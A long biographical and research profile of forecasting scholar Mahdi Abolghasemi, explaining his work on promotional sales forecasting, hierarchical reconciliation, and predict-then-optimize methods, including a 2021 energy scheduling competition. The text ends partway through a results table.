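# The career and research of Mahdi Abolghasemi, forecasting scholar

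## Education, university posts and professional roles

Mahdi Abolghasemi is a Senior Lecturer in Statistical Data Science at Queensland University of Technology (QUT) in Brisbane, Australia. He studies how to forecast quantities such as a product's supermarket sales during a price cut or a wind farm's power output, and how businesses should use these forecasts. His QUT profile, *Dr Mahdi Abolghasemi*, lists retail and energy as his fields of application. With Odko Ganbold and Kris Rotaru, he has also compared how well people and large language models (AI systems such as ChatGPT that answer written prompts) forecast sales.

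### Forecasts, adjustments and errors

A time series is a run of measurements of one quantity in order of time, usually at equal intervals, such as a shop's weekly sales of one breakfast cereal. A statistical forecast is a prediction that a formula or algorithm computes from past data. One of the older formulas, exponential smoothing, takes a weighted average of past values and gives the recent ones more weight. In its simplest version:

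next week's forecast = α × this week's sales + (1 − α) × this week's forecast

Here α is a number between 0 and 1. If α is 0.3 and the shop sold 1,100 boxes this week against a forecast of 1,000, next week's forecast is 0.3 × 1,100 + 0.7 × 1,000 = 1,030 boxes. A higher α makes the forecast respond more to the latest sales, and a lower one makes it smoother. Another family of methods, ARIMA (autoregressive integrated moving average), uses the correlations between a series and its own earlier values.

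Both methods extrapolate, so they "work well only when the future is similar to the past" (Abolghasemi, Gerlach and colleagues, 2019, *Demand forecasting in supply chain*). A week with a half-price offer is not much like the weeks before it. The planner often knows about the offer well in advance because their company agreed to it, but a formula that uses only past sales can't include it. An analyst can add price to the formula as a variable, and much of Abolghasemi's early research concerns ways of doing that. More commonly, someone changes the forecast by hand.

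Judgmental forecasting means either adjusting a statistical forecast or making a prediction from scratch. According to *Information use in supply chain forecasting*, an experimental study of such adjustments, staff usually review the statistical forecast using information from sales, marketing and logistics, and then may modify it. *Guided Judgement for Demand Forecasting in the Presence of Sales Promotions*, a thesis on the same problem, reports that people step in mainly to add this kind of contextual information. The practice takes up a lot of staff time, and Abolghasemi and Gerlach's group offered their own models partly as a way for managers to stop overriding the software by hand.

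To see what an adjustment is worth, one needs a measure of error. Suppose the cereal normally sells about 1,000 boxes a week and the statistical forecast for next week is 1,000. The planner knows that a half-price offer starts on Monday and raises the forecast to 2,100. Shoppers then buy 2,400. The absolute percentage error (APE) is the gap between the forecast and the actual value, as a percentage of the actual value:

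APE = |actual − forecast| ÷ actual × 100

The planner's forecast was 300 boxes short of 2,400, an APE of 12.5%. The unadjusted forecast would have missed by 1,400 boxes, an APE of about 58%. A lower APE is better, and because it has no units, an analyst can average it over products that sell in very different quantities. However, APE can't exceed 100% when a sales forecast is too low, because nobody forecasts negative sales, but it has no upper limit when the forecast is too high. It is also undefined for a week with no sales, because the formula would divide by zero.

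### From industrial engineering to a doctorate in statistics

Abolghasemi comes from Hamedan, Iran. In a 2021 interview with the International Institute of Forecasters, a society of researchers and practitioners, he described how he came to forecasting. He became interested in statistical thinking while studying industrial engineering as an undergraduate. For his master's degree he researched Bayesian networks and foresight, the branch of planning concerned with the long-term future. During that time he also worked for a year as a sales forecasting expert at the carmaker Hyundai.

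A Bayesian network is a diagram in which arrows join variables that depend on one another, with probabilities attached to each link. An analyst can use it to work forwards from causes to likely results, or backwards from a bad result to its most likely causes. *A New Approach for Supply Chain Risk Management* (Abolghasemi, Khodakarami and Tehranifard, 2015) illustrates how Abolghasemi used the method before he left Iran. The three, who gave Bu-Ali Sina University as their affiliation, started from the supply chain operations reference model, an industry standard that scores a supply chain on reliability, responsiveness, flexibility, costs and asset management. They turned its measures into a Bayesian network and applied it to one of the largest car companies in Iran. When they varied the inputs, total cost, which included labor, warranty, transport and inventory, affected the result most.

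They acknowledged that a network with many factors becomes hard or even impossible to solve, and that the company had little data for some of the measures. The study is about risk at a single firm rather than sales forecasting, but it already combines quantitative data with qualitative information, which Abolghasemi has continued to do in his work. He also began working on energy early, publishing with Reza Alizadeh on strategic planning for the energy industry in 2014 and again, in a larger team, in 2016.

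Abolghasemi moved to Australia because he "wanted to do something that has tangible, practical applications," he told the International Institute of Forecasters. He found a doctoral project in forecasting at the University of Newcastle, in New South Wales, and won a full scholarship.

Newcastle suited that ambition. The University of Newcastle's *Growing Australia's food industry on menu* (2015) announced a training centre for research on food and beverage supply chains, with $2.1 million from the Australian Research Council and support for ten doctoral students. The centre's industrial partners included the cereal maker Sanitarium and the drinks company Coca-Cola Amatil. The announcement names no students, so it doesn't show whether Abolghasemi was one of the ten. Still, the University of Queensland says he has built forecasting and optimization models for companies including Sanitarium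 and Coca-Cola.

According to the Mathematics Genealogy Project, Abolghasemi received his PhD in 2019 for a dissertation titled *Forecasting in supply chains: the impact of demand volatility in the presence of promotions*. The project lists three advisors, Eric Beh, Richard Gerlach and Garth Tarr. Beh worked at Newcastle and the other two at the University of Sydney, where Abolghasemi has also held a visiting position. In June 2018, he, Gerlach and Tarr gave a conference paper in Brisbane that compared machine learning with judgmentally adjusted statistical forecasts, about five years before the experiment with language models.

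### Monash, the University of Queensland and QUT

After his doctorate, Abolghasemi moved to Monash University in Melbourne. He was still a lecturer there on 29 November 2021, when he discussed promotions and volatile demand on the podcast Data Skeptic (2021). The episode's page, *Forecasting in Supply Chain*, places him in the Department of Data Science & AI. He taught an introduction to data science and a course on business modelling and optimization.

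Abolghasemi continued to work with Bayesian networks at Monash University. The university's *Supervisor's projects* listed a project for honours and master's students on combining machine learning with experts' judgment using these networks. In 2021 he published a conference paper with Muhammad Hamza, one of his Monash students, and Abraham Oshni Alvandi, in which they used Bayesian networks to forecast sales of a supermarket product under promotion.

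Abolghasemi's visiting position at Cardiff University dates from 2021 or earlier, since it appears in his biography from that year. Two of his co-authors, Aris Syntetos and Bahman Rostami-Tabar, work at Cardiff. The three published a study in 2022 on whether suppliers forecast better when they can see shops' point-of-sale data.

By 2022 Abolghasemi was a lecturer in data science at the University of Queensland in Brisbane, where he taught computational statistics, statistical methods for business, and machine learning for business. The Faculty of Science gave him an award for early-career teaching. He also joined Analytics for the Australian Grains Industry, a project outside his usual fields that the Grains Research & Development Corporation is funding from 2023 to 2027.

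He then moved to QUT, in the same city, where he works in the School of Mathematical Sciences. By the second semester of 2024, he was teaching a course there on modern computing techniques.

### The International Institute of Forecasters and its podcast

Much of Abolghasemi's professional activity outside universities is through the International Institute of Forecasters. He came across the institute in the first year of his PhD and attended its conference, the International Symposium on Forecasting, in 2017. He says he found the community welcoming and has attended regularly since.

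He sits on the editorial board of the *International Journal of Forecasting*, the main research journal of the International Institute of Forecasters. The institute lists him as a book review editor alongside Nikolaos Kourentzes of Sweden's Skövde AI Lab. His own review of Eric Siegel's *Predictive Analytics*, a popular book on the uses of prediction, appeared in the journal in 2023. The journal has also published several of his research papers, including the comparison of people with language models.

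The podcast *Forecasting Impact* began in February 2021, sponsored by the International Institute of Forecasters. Abolghasemi describes himself as its founder and founding chair. The institute's launch notice, *IIF podcast forecasting impact* (2021), credits five creators: Abolghasemi, Shari De Baets, Michał Chojnowski, Anna Sroginis and Sarah Van der Auweraer. The two descriptions could both be true if he led the group. The five wrote an article about the podcast together in 2022. Their stated aims for the podcast were to spread the science and practice of forecasting, enlarge the community around it, and bring academics and industry into closer contact.

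The first guest was Rob Hyndman, a Monash professor who has written widely used forecasting software and became Abolghasemi's co-author on two papers about sales hierarchies. Later guests have included Spyros Makridakis, Robert Fildes and Galit Shmueli, as well as professional forecasters at Tesco, Apple and Airbnb. Siegel, whose book Abolghasemi reviewed, has appeared twice.

The show started as a monthly and now comes out every two months. The International Institute of Forecasters' *Listen and subscribe* now lists Laila Ahadi-Akhlaghi, a technical advisor at the public health organization JSI, as chair and Abolghasemi as one of several co-hosts. Abolghasemi says the show has an audience in more than 130 countries, though that figure doesn't measure how many people listen.

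### Industry partners, funding and students

His list of industry partners is long for an academic statistician. At QUT he names Sanitarium, the supermarket chains Coles and Woolworths, the building products company CSR, a water utility, the Australian Energy Market Operator, which runs the country's main electricity market, and the Australian Renewable Energy Agency, a government funder. The University of Queensland also lists Coca-Cola and the Waterloo Wind Farm. He worked with these organizations "in different capacities", so the work probably ranged from short consulting jobs to building models in daily use.

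The University of Queensland says Abolghasemi has consulted for "dozens of companies", while on his own site he mentions half a dozen since 2016, in Australia, Europe and the Middle East, with which he developed analytical models for supply chains. The smaller number is more informative because it covers a specific kind of work over a specific period. He also claims on the site that the gap between the problems academics study and the problems companies have is much smaller in forecasting and data science than elsewhere. That may well be true for someone whose doctoral data came from a consumer goods company, but it is harder to judge for the field as a whole.

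Abolghasemi reports more than $900,000 in research funding from Australian and international bodies. He has received awards from organizations including the Australian Mathematical Society and the IEEE Computational Intelligence Society, which ran the energy scheduling competition he published on in 2021. He gained a teaching qualification, Fellowship of the Higher Education Academy, in 2023, and QUT gave him an early-career prize for research collegiality in 2025.

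In 2026 he won a grant from the International Institute of Forecasters and the software company SAS for a project on federated hierarchical learning. Federated learning trains a shared model on data that stay with their separate owners, so companies can benefit from one another's records without handing them over. Hierarchical data are series that add up to other series, as store sales add up to national sales. In the 2024 round, the grant programme made two awards of $10,000 each, one for methodology and one for business applications (International Institute of Forecasters, *IIF SAS grant for research in forecasting winners announced*, 2025).

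The grant overlaps with Yingjie Zhao's doctoral thesis, which Abolghasemi lists under the title *Federated Hierarchical Forecasting* in his research group, Forecasting Insights and Decision Making. Other students at QUT are working on probabilistic forecasts of renewable energy, which attach a likelihood to each possible output, and on electricity load and prices. Mitchell Keegan, who began his doctorate at the University of Queensland, studies how to combine prediction with optimization, the mathematics of choosing the best action under constraints. In 2023 Keegan and Abolghasemi published a method for finding approximate solutions to the knapsack problem, a standard optimization problem that involves choosing the most valuable set of items within a weight limit.

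Abolghasemi has also been an associate supervisor on two projects further from his usual subjects, a doctorate on statistical modelling for Queensland's primary industries and a master's project on predicting which athletes will win Olympic and Paralympic medals.

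## Forecasting sales under promotions and across hierarchies

### Why promotions defeat simple methods

A promotion makes simple exponential smoothing wrong twice, once during the offer and again afterwards. Suppose a product sells 1,000 units in an ordinary week and the forecast has settled at that level. A promotion then doubles sales to 2,000. The forecast for that week is still 1,000, which is 50% too low. With a smoothing weight α of 0.3, the forecast for the following week becomes:

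0.3 × 2,000 + 0.7 × 1,000 = 1,300

If sales return to 1,000, this forecast is 30% too high. The next forecast is 1,210, still 21% too high, and the excess shrinks by only 30% a week after that. A lower α would reduce the second error but not the first.

A regression, which estimates how one quantity depends on others, can avoid both errors. Let P equal 1 in a promotion week and 0 in any other week. From past sales, the regression estimates:

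sales = 1,000 + 1,000 × P

The first number is ordinary sales and the second is the promotion uplift, the extra sales the promotion causes. The forecast is now 2,000 for the week of the offer and 1,000 for the week after. In practice, shoppers also stock up during an offer and buy less afterwards, so a model may need to allow for that dip.

The regression needs the dates of future promotions. Abolghasemi, Eshragh and colleagues (2019) found in *Demand Forecasting in the Presence of Systematic Events* that two Australian food and drink manufacturers set their promotional calendars for the whole following year and allowed no changes in the last four weeks before an offer. The regression also needs enough past promotions of the same kind, which are harder to find, because a half-price offer at the store entrance sells far more than a small discount on the usual shelf.

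### Two studies of promotions

Abolghasemi wrote that paper with Ali Eshragh, Jason Hurley and Behnam Fahimnia, and it appeared in the *International Journal of Production Economics* in 2020. Its method sorts promotions into types before estimating an uplift for each. The companies' own forecasters first name the features of a promotion that they think matter, such as the size of the discount and the position of the display. A statistical test then keeps the features that make a significant difference to sales. Each combination of features with its own typical uplift becomes a "state", and the forecast for week t is:

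sales(t) = c + a₁ × sales(t−1) + a₂ × sales(t−2) + u

Here c, a₁ and a₂ are numbers the analyst estimates from past data, and u is the uplift for that week's state, or zero if there is no promotion. Since the equation uses total past sales, a promotion can also affect the next two forecasts, by an amount that depends on a₁ and a₂.

At the first company, the product sold an average of 450 units in ordinary weeks and 9,798 in promotion weeks. Four forecasters with 2 to 20 years of experience adjusted the company's exponential smoothing forecasts by hand. The researchers fitted their model to 80 weeks of sales and compared its forecasts with the adjusted ones over the next 20 weeks. The model's average error was 329 units, 47% lower than the adjusted forecasts' 622. At the second company, the model's error was about 55% lower, also over 20 weeks.

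The average absolute percentage error (APE) improved much less, from 47.1% to 41.7% at the first company and from 48.6% to 41.7% at the second. An average APE weights quiet weeks and promotion weeks equally, so the model probably improved most in the weeks with the highest sales, which matter most for stock and production. However, the study covers one product per company, and the first product had only 16 promotions in 100 weeks, so a 20-week test would normally include about three. The method also can't handle new products, which have no sales history, and someone has to define the states by hand.

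The other 2020 paper, in *Computers & Industrial Engineering*, covers many more products. Abolghasemi wrote it with Beh, Tarr and Gerlach, the three doctoral advisors. They used 112 weeks of sales data from an Australian food manufacturer, made up of 843 series that each tracked one product at one location. Promotions raised sales by up to 60 times in the most volatile series. Price was the only explanatory variable available, but its correlation with sales averaged −0.83, so it could account for much of the variation.

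Abolghasemi and colleagues grouped the series by coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of sales divided by the mean, and compared nine methods on the last eight weeks. Their own hybrid method uses ARIMA to forecast ordinary sales and a regression on price to forecast the uplift, with a separate fit for each range of promotional prices. The table gives the mean absolute scaled error (MASE), which is the average size of the forecast error divided by the average change in sales from one week to the next. Lower scores are better. The table omits the ninth method, Theta, which scored the same as plain ARIMA.

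| Method | Uses price | Low volatility (311 series) | Moderate (255 series) | High (277 series) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid | Yes | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| ARIMA with price | Yes | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.39 |
| Dynamic linear regression | Yes | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.40 |
| Support vector regression | Yes | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.41 |
| Neural network | Yes | 0.19 | 0.25 | 1.10 |
| Exponential smoothing with price | Yes | 0.30 | 0.51 | 1.40 |
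| ARIMA | No | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.81 |
| Exponential smoothing | No | 0.28 | 0.45 | 1.07 |

For the two thirds of the series with low or moderate volatility, a simple model, ARIMA with price, had the lowest error, ahead of the hybrid and both machine learning methods (support vector regression and the neural network). In the most volatile group, the hybrid's error was less than half that of any other method, and the neural network did worse than plain ARIMA, which did not use price. Adding price made exponential smoothing worse in every group, which surprised the researchers, who did not explain it. The test covered only eight weeks and one manufacturer, so small differences in error mean little, but the hybrid's lead in the most volatile group is large.

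### Making forecasts add up

A manufacturer also needs forecasts at several levels. Forecasts of total sales guide production and budgets, while forecasts for each distribution centre guide deliveries. Hierarchical forecasting covers all these levels together. Past sales at the distribution centres always add up to total sales, but forecasts made separately for each level usually don't. Two centres might have forecasts of 60 and 50 units while the forecast for their total is 100, so the delivery plan would assume 10 more units than the production plan.

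Reconciliation means changing the forecasts so that the parts sum to the totals. The bottom-up method keeps the store forecasts and replaces the total with 110. The top-down method keeps the total of 100 and divides it among the stores, typically by their past shares of sales. The middle-out method starts with forecasts at a level in between, then adds them up to get the higher levels and divides them to get the lower ones.

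Each of these ignores the forecasts at other levels. Rob Hyndman and other researchers developed an alternative over a series of papers, in which all the forecasts contribute. In its simplest form, ordinary least squares, the formula is:

ỹ = S(S′S)⁻¹S′ŷ

Here ŷ is the list of original forecasts (100, 60, 50) and ỹ is the reconciled list. S is a table of ones and zeros that records which stores belong to which total, and S′ is S with its rows and columns swapped. The formula finds the forecasts that add up and are closest to the originals, measured by the sum of squared changes. In the example, it divides the gap of 10 equally, taking 3.3 from each store and adding 3.3 to the total, which gives (103.3, 56.7, 46.7).

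Equal changes make little sense if some forecasts are much less reliable than others. Minimum trace reconciliation (MinT) therefore uses the sizes of past errors and the correlations between them:

ỹ = S(S′W⁻¹S)⁻¹S′W⁻¹ŷ

W is a table of the variances and covariances of the forecast errors. Suppose the errors are uncorrelated and the second store's errors have eight times the variance of the first store's or the total's. Reconciliation then changes the second store's forecast by 8 of the 10 units, and the reconciled forecasts are 59 and 42 for the stores and 101 for the total. W is hard to estimate, especially in a large hierarchy or for forecasts several weeks ahead.

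### Machine learning in sales hierarchies

Promotions also make hierarchies harder to forecast because they change each part's share of the total. Suppose two retailers normally sell 1,000 units each, and one doubles its sales during an offer. A top-down forecast that correctly predicts the total of 3,000 but divides it using their usual shares gives each retailer 1,500. That is 25% too low for the retailer with the offer and 50% too high for the other.

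Abolghasemi's first paper on the problem, *Machine learning applications in time series hierarchical forecasting* (2019), written with Hyndman, Tarr and the Monash researcher Christoph Bergmeir, let the shares change over time. They used 61 hierarchies of breakfast products, each with a national total, two retailers and 12 distribution centres. They forecast each retailer's sales and trained machine learning models to predict how those sales would divide among its distribution centres. The best model was XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before. It was more accurate at the distribution centres than any other method, including forecasting them directly. At the top level, a direct forecast of total sales was significantly better, even though the retailers' sales patterns differed. Abolghasemi, Tarr and Bergmeir published a journal version in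 2024.

A second approach uses machine learning to do the reconciliation. In *Hierarchical forecast reconciliation with machine learning*, Spiliotis, Abolghasemi and colleagues (2020) trained a separate model for each series at the bottom of the hierarchy to predict its actual sales from the original forecasts for every series at every level. They added up these predictions to get forecasts for the higher levels. Unlike MinT, this method can ignore forecasts that don't help and allows for nonlinear relationships between the series.

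They tested it on 55 of the breakfast-product hierarchies and on 20 years of Australian tourism data, and published the paper in *Applied Soft Computing* in 2021. On the sales data, a random forest (an average of many decision trees) had a mean error (MASE) of 0.449, about 13% lower than MinT's 0.519 and bottom-up's 0.516. On a measure that penalizes large errors more heavily, the random forest still came first, but XGBoost fell slightly behind both MinT and bottom-up. On the tourism data, the best machine learning method had a MASE of 0.920, almost the same as MinT's 0.925. The researchers think the method helps most when series in a hierarchy behave differently, as they do when retailers run promotions at different times.

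In a third paper, *Model selection in reconciling hierarchical time series*, Abolghasemi, Hyndman and colleagues (2020) kept the standard methods unchanged and tried to predict which would work best for each hierarchy. They described each series by 32 features, such as its trend and randomness, and an XGBoost classifier used these to choose bottom-up, top-down or MinT. The same 55 products were a good test because no method dominated. MinT was best in 38% of cases, bottom-up in 37% and top-down in 25%.

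Choosing the method by features gave forecasts about 4% more accurate than always using bottom-up, 9% more than top-down and 2% more than MinT. For total sales, however, this approach was about 6% less accurate than top-down. The classifier was not very good. Bottom-up was the best method 55% of the time when the classifier chose it, but top-down was the best only 22% of the time when chosen, no better than a random pick. The paper, published in *Machine Learning* in 2022, supports choosing a method case by case, but a 2% gain over MinT may not justify the extra work for a company that already uses MinT.

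These studies train on fairly short records, about 120 weeks for each product. One way to compensate is to train a single "global" model on many series at once. *Local vs. Global Models for Hierarchical Forecasting* (Zhao and Abolghasemi, 2024) compares such models with the usual practice of fitting one model to each series.

### Sharing shop sales with suppliers

Better data might improve forecasts more than a better method. A manufacturer usually sees only the orders from distribution centres, but retailers can also share point-of-sale data, the record of what shoppers bought. Earlier researchers disagreed on whether this data helps the manufacturer forecast orders.

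*The value of point of sales information in upstream supply chain forecasting* (Abolghasemi, Rostami-Tabar and Syntetos, 2023) compares forecasts based on past orders with forecasts based on point-of-sale data, using the same four statistical methods for both. The data were 684 series from a food manufacturer that supplied more than 2,000 shops through 12 distribution centres. Forecasts from past orders were 6% to 15% more accurate, and point-of-sale data did particularly badly during promotions. One likely reason is that the manufacturer couldn't see the distribution centres' stock levels or ordering rules. A centre may order well before a promotion begins, or order nothing afterwards because it still has stock.

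The researchers compared the two sources but did not test using them together. In 2025 Abolghasemi returned to the comparison in a sole-authored paper on hierarchical forecasting, *The power of information sharing*.

### Giving some levels more weight

MinT minimizes the total error across a hierarchy, but it can make forecasts at some levels less accurate, and a company may care about one level far more than the rest. It also corrects forecasts only after the models have produced them. In June 2026 Abolghasemi and three QUT colleagues, Arwen Nugteren, Kerrie Mengersen and Christopher Drovandi, proposed combining forecasting and correction in one step with Bayesian statistics. A Bayesian analyst starts with a prior, a probability distribution for a model's unknown parameters, and updates it using the data. The resulting forecasts include probabilities.

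Nugteren, Abolghasemi and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Bayes meets hierarchical forecasting*, combine three components, which multiply together:

updated probability ∝ shared prior × coherence penalty × (fit to the chosen series)^λ × fit to the other series

Under the shared prior, related series are expected to have similar parameters, such as smoothing weights, so their data can inform the estimates for a series with few observations. The coherence penalty lowers the probability of parameters whose forecasts don't add up. The penalty is soft, so small gaps can remain, and the forecaster sets how large they may be. The exponent λ weights the chosen series. Setting it to 2 has the same effect as observing each data point in the series twice.

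In simulations, the shared prior helped mainly when data were scarce. It cut the overall error by 3.8% with 10 observations per series, but by only 0.2% with 50. Weighting the top level increased the error there, because the forecasting model described that level poorly. The paper's text reports an improvement, but its table shows the error rising from 12.85 to 12.94, and only the coverage of the prediction intervals getting closer to its target. Weighting the bottom level, where the model fitted better, reduced the error at every level.

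The main test used monthly data on nights that Australians spent away from home, from 1998 to 2016, for 76 regions and four purposes of travel. When the researchers weighted the national total by the number of bottom-level series that feed into it, its error was 1,764, compared with 1,884 for the same model without the weighting and 1,782 for MinT. Across all levels, the methods were within about 1.5% of one another. A forecaster would therefore notice a benefit at the weighted level, though the advantage over MinT there is only about 1%.

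The weighting has drawbacks. Compared with separate models, the penalty reduced the average gap between the national forecast and the sum of the regions by 79% without the weighting but only 27% with it. The weighting also makes the forecasts overconfident, because it treats the data as more plentiful than they are. The 95% prediction intervals for the national total contained the true value 90% of the time, although MinT's did worse, at 80% to 88%. A company that needs its figures to add up exactly would have to use another method or reconcile the results afterwards.

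Computing time may be the biggest obstacle for a retailer with thousands of products. With the tighter coherence penalty, the model took up to four hours on a high-performance computer for each eight-year window of tourism data. Nugteren and colleagues suggest faster approximations but have not yet tested them.

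## Forecasts judged by the decisions they lead to

### Why a better forecast can cost more

The studies of promotions and hierarchies rank forecasts by the size of their errors. But businesses use forecasts to make decisions, and errors of similar size can have very different costs. Suppose a shop orders as many units as it expects to sell. Each unit it runs short costs $4 in lost profit, and each unit left over costs $1. If demand is 100 units, a forecast of 90 leaves the shop 10 short and costs it $40, while a forecast of 112 leaves 12 over and costs it $12. The second forecast is less accurate, with an APE of 12% instead of 10%, but it costs the shop less.

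These amounts are decision costs, meaning what an action chosen from a forecast costs once the true values are known. In the usual procedure, predict-then-optimize, a forecasting model first estimates the unknown quantities, and a separate optimization model then chooses the best action as if those estimates were true. The forecasting model is normally trained to minimize an average error that counts overforecasts and underforecasts equally, so the $4 and the $1 don't affect its training.

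The shop would do better to order more than the middle of the likely range of demand. One more unit saves $4 if demand exceeds the order and wastes $1 if it doesn't, so adding units pays until the chance of running short falls to 20%. A forecast that minimizes average absolute error falls in the middle of the range, where that chance is 50%.

*The intersection of machine learning with forecasting and optimisation* (Abolghasemi, 2022), which became a book chapter in 2023, argues for joining the two steps. One way is to train the forecasting model on regret, the cost of the decision it leads to minus the cost of the best decision in hindsight. In the shop example, a perfect order costs nothing, so the regrets are $40 and $12. Most models learn by small adjustments, but a decision such as which route to drive may stay the same over many small changes in the forecast and then switch suddenly.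 Researchers therefore substitute a smoother function that approximates regret. In one study the chapter reviews, models trained this way often forecast less accurately than conventional ones but led to significantly better decisions.

However, someone has to design a substitute function for each new problem, and Abolghasemi notes that most tests have used problems with linear costs. Training can also take too long because the computer may have to solve the optimization problem repeatedly.

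### The 2021 energy scheduling competition

Abolghasemi's main test of these ideas was a 2021 competition sponsored by the IEEE Computational Intelligence Society. Using data from Monash University's Clayton campus, entrants forecast electricity demand at six buildings and output from six solar installations for every 15 minutes of November 2020. They then scheduled classes and the use of two batteries for the month, aiming to minimize the electricity cost. Classes had to fit into the available rooms between 9 am and 5 pm on weekdays, and some had to take place on an earlier day than others. One-off activities were optional and earned a profit. The organizers set ten versions of the problem, the larger ones with 200 recurring and 100 one-off activities.

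Bergmeir, de Nijs and colleagues (2022), in *Comparison and Evaluation of Methods for a Predict+Optimize Problem in Renewable Energy*, give the objective function, which entrants had to minimize:

O = Σₜ (0.25 × Pₜ ÷ 1000 × eₜ) + 0.005 × (maxₜ Pₜ)² − Σᵢ dᵢ × (valueᵢ − oᵢ × penaltyᵢ)

The first term is the cost of energy, where Pₜ is the total load in kilowatts during period t, after subtracting solar power and allowing for the batteries. The wholesale price, eₜ, is in dollars per megawatt-hour. The second term is a charge on the month's highest load. The third is the profit from one-off activities, where dᵢ is 1 if activity i goes ahead and oᵢ is 1 if it takes place outside office hours.

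Because the second term squares the peak, a single bad quarter of an hour can be expensive. If the month's highest load rises from 400 to 500 kilowatts, the charge rises from $800 to $1,250. At $50 per megawatt-hour, the extra energy itself costs $1.25. (The organizers' text puts the charge at $5 per squared megawatt, but their formula works out at $5,000.)

The competition was easier than real scheduling in one respect, since entrants could use the actual weather and electricity prices for the month.

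### The winning entry

Abolghasemi entered the IEEE CIS 3rd Technical Challenge with Rasul Esmaeilbeigi, an optimization researcher then at Deakin University. Abolghasemi did the forecasting and Esmaeilbeigi the optimization. *State-of-the-art predictive and prescriptive analytics for IEEE CIS 3rd Technical Challenge* (Abolghasemi and Esmaeilbeigi, 2021) describes their method.

They first tried filling gaps in the data with averages for the same hour and day, but this made the forecasts significantly worse, so they deleted those periods instead. For each of the 12 series, they then trained two models with LightGBM, a decision-tree method similar to XGBoost. One used daily weather and the other hourly weather, and both used calendar information such as the hour and day of the week. The submitted forecast combined the two. A third model, using both kinds of weather data, had improved accuracy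 on October's data, but they ran out of time to include it.

Subtracting the solar forecasts from the building forecasts gave the net base load, the campus's demand before any classes or battery use. Esmaeilbeigi's optimization model used yes-or-no variables for whether each activity starts in a given period and whether each battery is charging or discharging. Optimization software handles linear costs much more easily than squared ones, so the model also includes a variable λᵢ for every whole number i, equal to 1 if the peak, rounded up, is i kilowatts and 0 otherwise. The sum of i² × λᵢ then gives the squared peak without squaring any variable.

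The last step was to stop relying on one forecast. The two researchers gave the optimizer six forecasts, or scenarios, and looked for the one schedule with the lowest average cost:

minimize (1 ÷ 6) × Σₛ (energy costₛ + peak chargeₛ) − profit from one-off activities

The shop example shows why this can help. If demand is equally likely to be 90, 100 or 120, ordering the average, about 103, would cost $28 on average, mostly because of the shortage when demand is 120. Ordering 120 would cost $17 on average. The scenarios include the possibility that demand reaches 120, which the average forecast leaves out.

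Even with these simplifications, the problem was too large to solve exactly. The team used Gurobi, a commercial solver, and worked in stages, for example fixing the activities first and then optimizing the batteries. Their schedules were within about 2.5% of the best possible cost for the forecasts they used.

### What the ranking shows

Abolghasemi and Esmaeilbeigi report that they came first in optimization and second in prediction. The organizers' comparison of the seven best entries confirms both rankings. Abolghasemi co-wrote that comparison and worked in the same Monash department as its lead authors during the competition. However, a fixed formula determined the costs, and every shortlisted team had to submit code that reproduced its results.

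| Entry | Forecast error (MASE) | Total cost | Forecasts given to the optimizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abolghasemi and Esmaeilbeigi | 0.744 | $328,359 | Six, minimizing average cost |
| Richard Bean | 0.646 | $335,107 | One |
| Honda Research Institute | 0.856 | $339,160 | One |
| EVERGi | 0.807 | $340,726 | One |
| QSZU-PolyU | 0.775 | $342,810 | One |
| FRESNO | 1.870 | $357,210 | One |
| Akylas Stratigakos | 0.847 | $363,168 | Several, minimizing the worst cost |

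The winning cost was 2% below the next best. The six scenarios may not explain this lead, because the only other entry to use scenarios came last, and the teams also differed in their solvers, computing power and luck. EVERGi accidentally scheduled one battery instead of two and would otherwise have come second. The Honda team came third although its demand forecast was simply the median of the previous eight weeks.

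Bergmeir and colleagues found only a weak correlation between forecast accuracy and cost across the competition. The correlation was weak partly because the accuracy measure, MASE, gives each of the 12 series the same weight, even though Building 3 used more electricity than the other five buildings combined and Building 4 used about as much as a kettle. The correlation was higher when the organizers measured errors in kilowatts.

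### Too high or too low?

In *How to predict and optimise with asymmetric error metrics* (2022), Abolghasemi and Richard Bean, the runner-up, ran different forecasts through the same optimizer to separate the effect of the forecast from that of the optimizer. They used one of the small versions of the competition problem and left out the one-off activities. They tested eight real forecasts, six from the competition and two new ones, and ten artificial forecasts made by raising or lowering the actual values by 10% to 50%.

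With a perfect forecast, the cost was $32,494. Among the artificial forecasts, those that were too high usually led to higher costs than those that were too low by the same percentage. Forecasts 30% too high led to a cost of $33,331, compared with $32,920 for those 30% too low. At 50%, the costs were $36,338 and $34,204. The two costs were nearly equal only at 40%.

The opposite was true of the real forecasts. The average size of their underforecasts had a correlation of 0.80 with cost, compared with only 0.08 for overforecasts. Abolghasemi and Bean attribute this to the peak charge. If the forecast for a busy period is too low, the optimizer may schedule more classes or charge a battery then, which raises the month's highest load.

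The two results are compatible if timing matters more than the overall level. A forecast that is 50% too low in every period still correctly shows which periods are busiest. Its cost was about the same as that of the best real forecast, $34,204 against $34,216, although its average error was almost five times as large. Real forecasts are wrong by different amounts at different times, so they can make a busy period look quiet.

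Overall accuracy still mattered. The correlation between average absolute error and cost was 0.90 across the eight real forecasts and the perfect forecast, but the perfect forecast is far from the rest, and without it the correlation is about 0.6. The costs are also uncertain. The real forecasts differed in cost by less than 4%, and the solver stopped after a week on each forecast, usually before it could rule out a further saving of 3% to 10%.

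Abolghasemi and Bean then fitted an error measure that penalizes underforecasts more heavily. For the real forecasts, its correlation with cost was 0.88, no better than the ordinary absolute error's. They suggest using it to adjust a forecast before optimization, but they did not test whether the adjustment saves money. The study gives a plausible reason to avoid underforecasting peaks, but it covers only one month, one campus and one small scheduling problem, which is too little to determine how large the adjustment should be.

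### Predicting the decision itself

The second approach in the book chapter trains a machine learning model on many problems that an optimizer has already solved. The trained model then predicts the solution to a new problem without using the optimizer, which is attractive mainly because it is faster.

In *How to effectively use machine learning models to predict the solutions*, Abolghasemi, Abbasi and colleagues (2021) tried this on a network of four hospitals and a central blood bank. Each morning, before knowing the day's demand, the hospitals decide how much blood to order and how much to send to one another. Ordering too little risks a shortage, while ordering too much ties up stock and leads to waste, because blood in the study expires after 11 days.

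An existing optimization model had solved this problem for 18,500 simulated days, and the researchers trained their models on the first 16,650. Their models took in 44 numbers, the stock of each age of blood at each hospital, and predicted 136 decisions, consisting of four orders and 132 possible transfers. The researchers then ran the predicted decisions through the simulation to find the average daily cost, in the model's own units.

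| Method | Total cost | Shortage cost | Constraint violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimizer | 74.51 | 5.33 | – |
| LightGBM, absolute error | 76.54 | 5.02 | 21 |
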